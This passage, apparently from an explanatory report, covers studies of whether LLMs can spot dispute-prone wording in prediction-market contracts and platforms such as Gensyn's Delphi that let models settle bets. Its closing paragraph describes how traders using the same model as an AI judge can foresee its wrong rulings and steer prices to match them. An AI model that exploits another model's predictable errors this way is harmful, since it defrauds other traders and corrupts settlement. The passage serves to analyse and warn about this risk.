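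Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, which Hall published in July 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. GPT-4.1 graded contracts for ten flaws, each on a scale from 0 (clear) to 3 (severely ambiguous). The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict disputes from those grades. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the model picked the disputed one about three times out of four. The most useful warning signs were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and no named source for the outcome.

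Differences in method can explain much of the conflict. The model in Hall's study used a large sample to learn which flaws go with disputes, whereas Wen and colleagues' models had only twelve examples. Hall's study also left out disputes raised too early, which have little to do with wording, while Wen and colleagues counted every dispute.

GPT-4o's poor result is evidence that wording matters. The published figures imply that it flagged 144 of the 549 disputed contracts and 254 of the 549 undisputed ones. A result so far below chance is very unlikely to be luck, so the rules must have contained some information about disputes. GPT-4o interpreted that information the wrong way round, perhaps because it treated long, careful rules as a sign of risk. Reversing all its answers would have given an accuracy of 60%, better than Claude's.

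Hall's result may be somewhat inflated. GPT-4.1's training data may have included famous disputes such as the one over Zelensky's suit, and the researchers plan to test the method on contracts that haven't ended yet. They also tried several statistical methods and reported the best. Unclear wording may not cause the disputes, since some events are hard both to describe and to judge. Even so, a platform loses little by running such a check before trading starts, when it can still change the rules without taking money from anyone.

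### Where a model already decides

At least one platform, Gensyn's Delphi, now lets LLMs settle bets. FalconX praised it for making rulings more predictable. Gensyn stated at its launch that AI settles the outcomes and that no central body controls a market once it is live. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* confirms that the platform has since moved from testing to real trading. These statements do not show how often its verdicts are right.

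The larger platforms have been more cautious. In June 2026, Polymarket's token holders still had the final say over the Iran contract. According to Kota, Kalshi's own staff make its rulings.

Gensyn expects AI agents to do more of the trading on Delphi as well as the judging. A trader that uses the same model as the judge can run it on the contract and predict its mistakes. If the judge is likely to rule "yes" on an event that didn't happen, such traders will buy "yes" and push the price up, so the price will agree with the wrong verdict.
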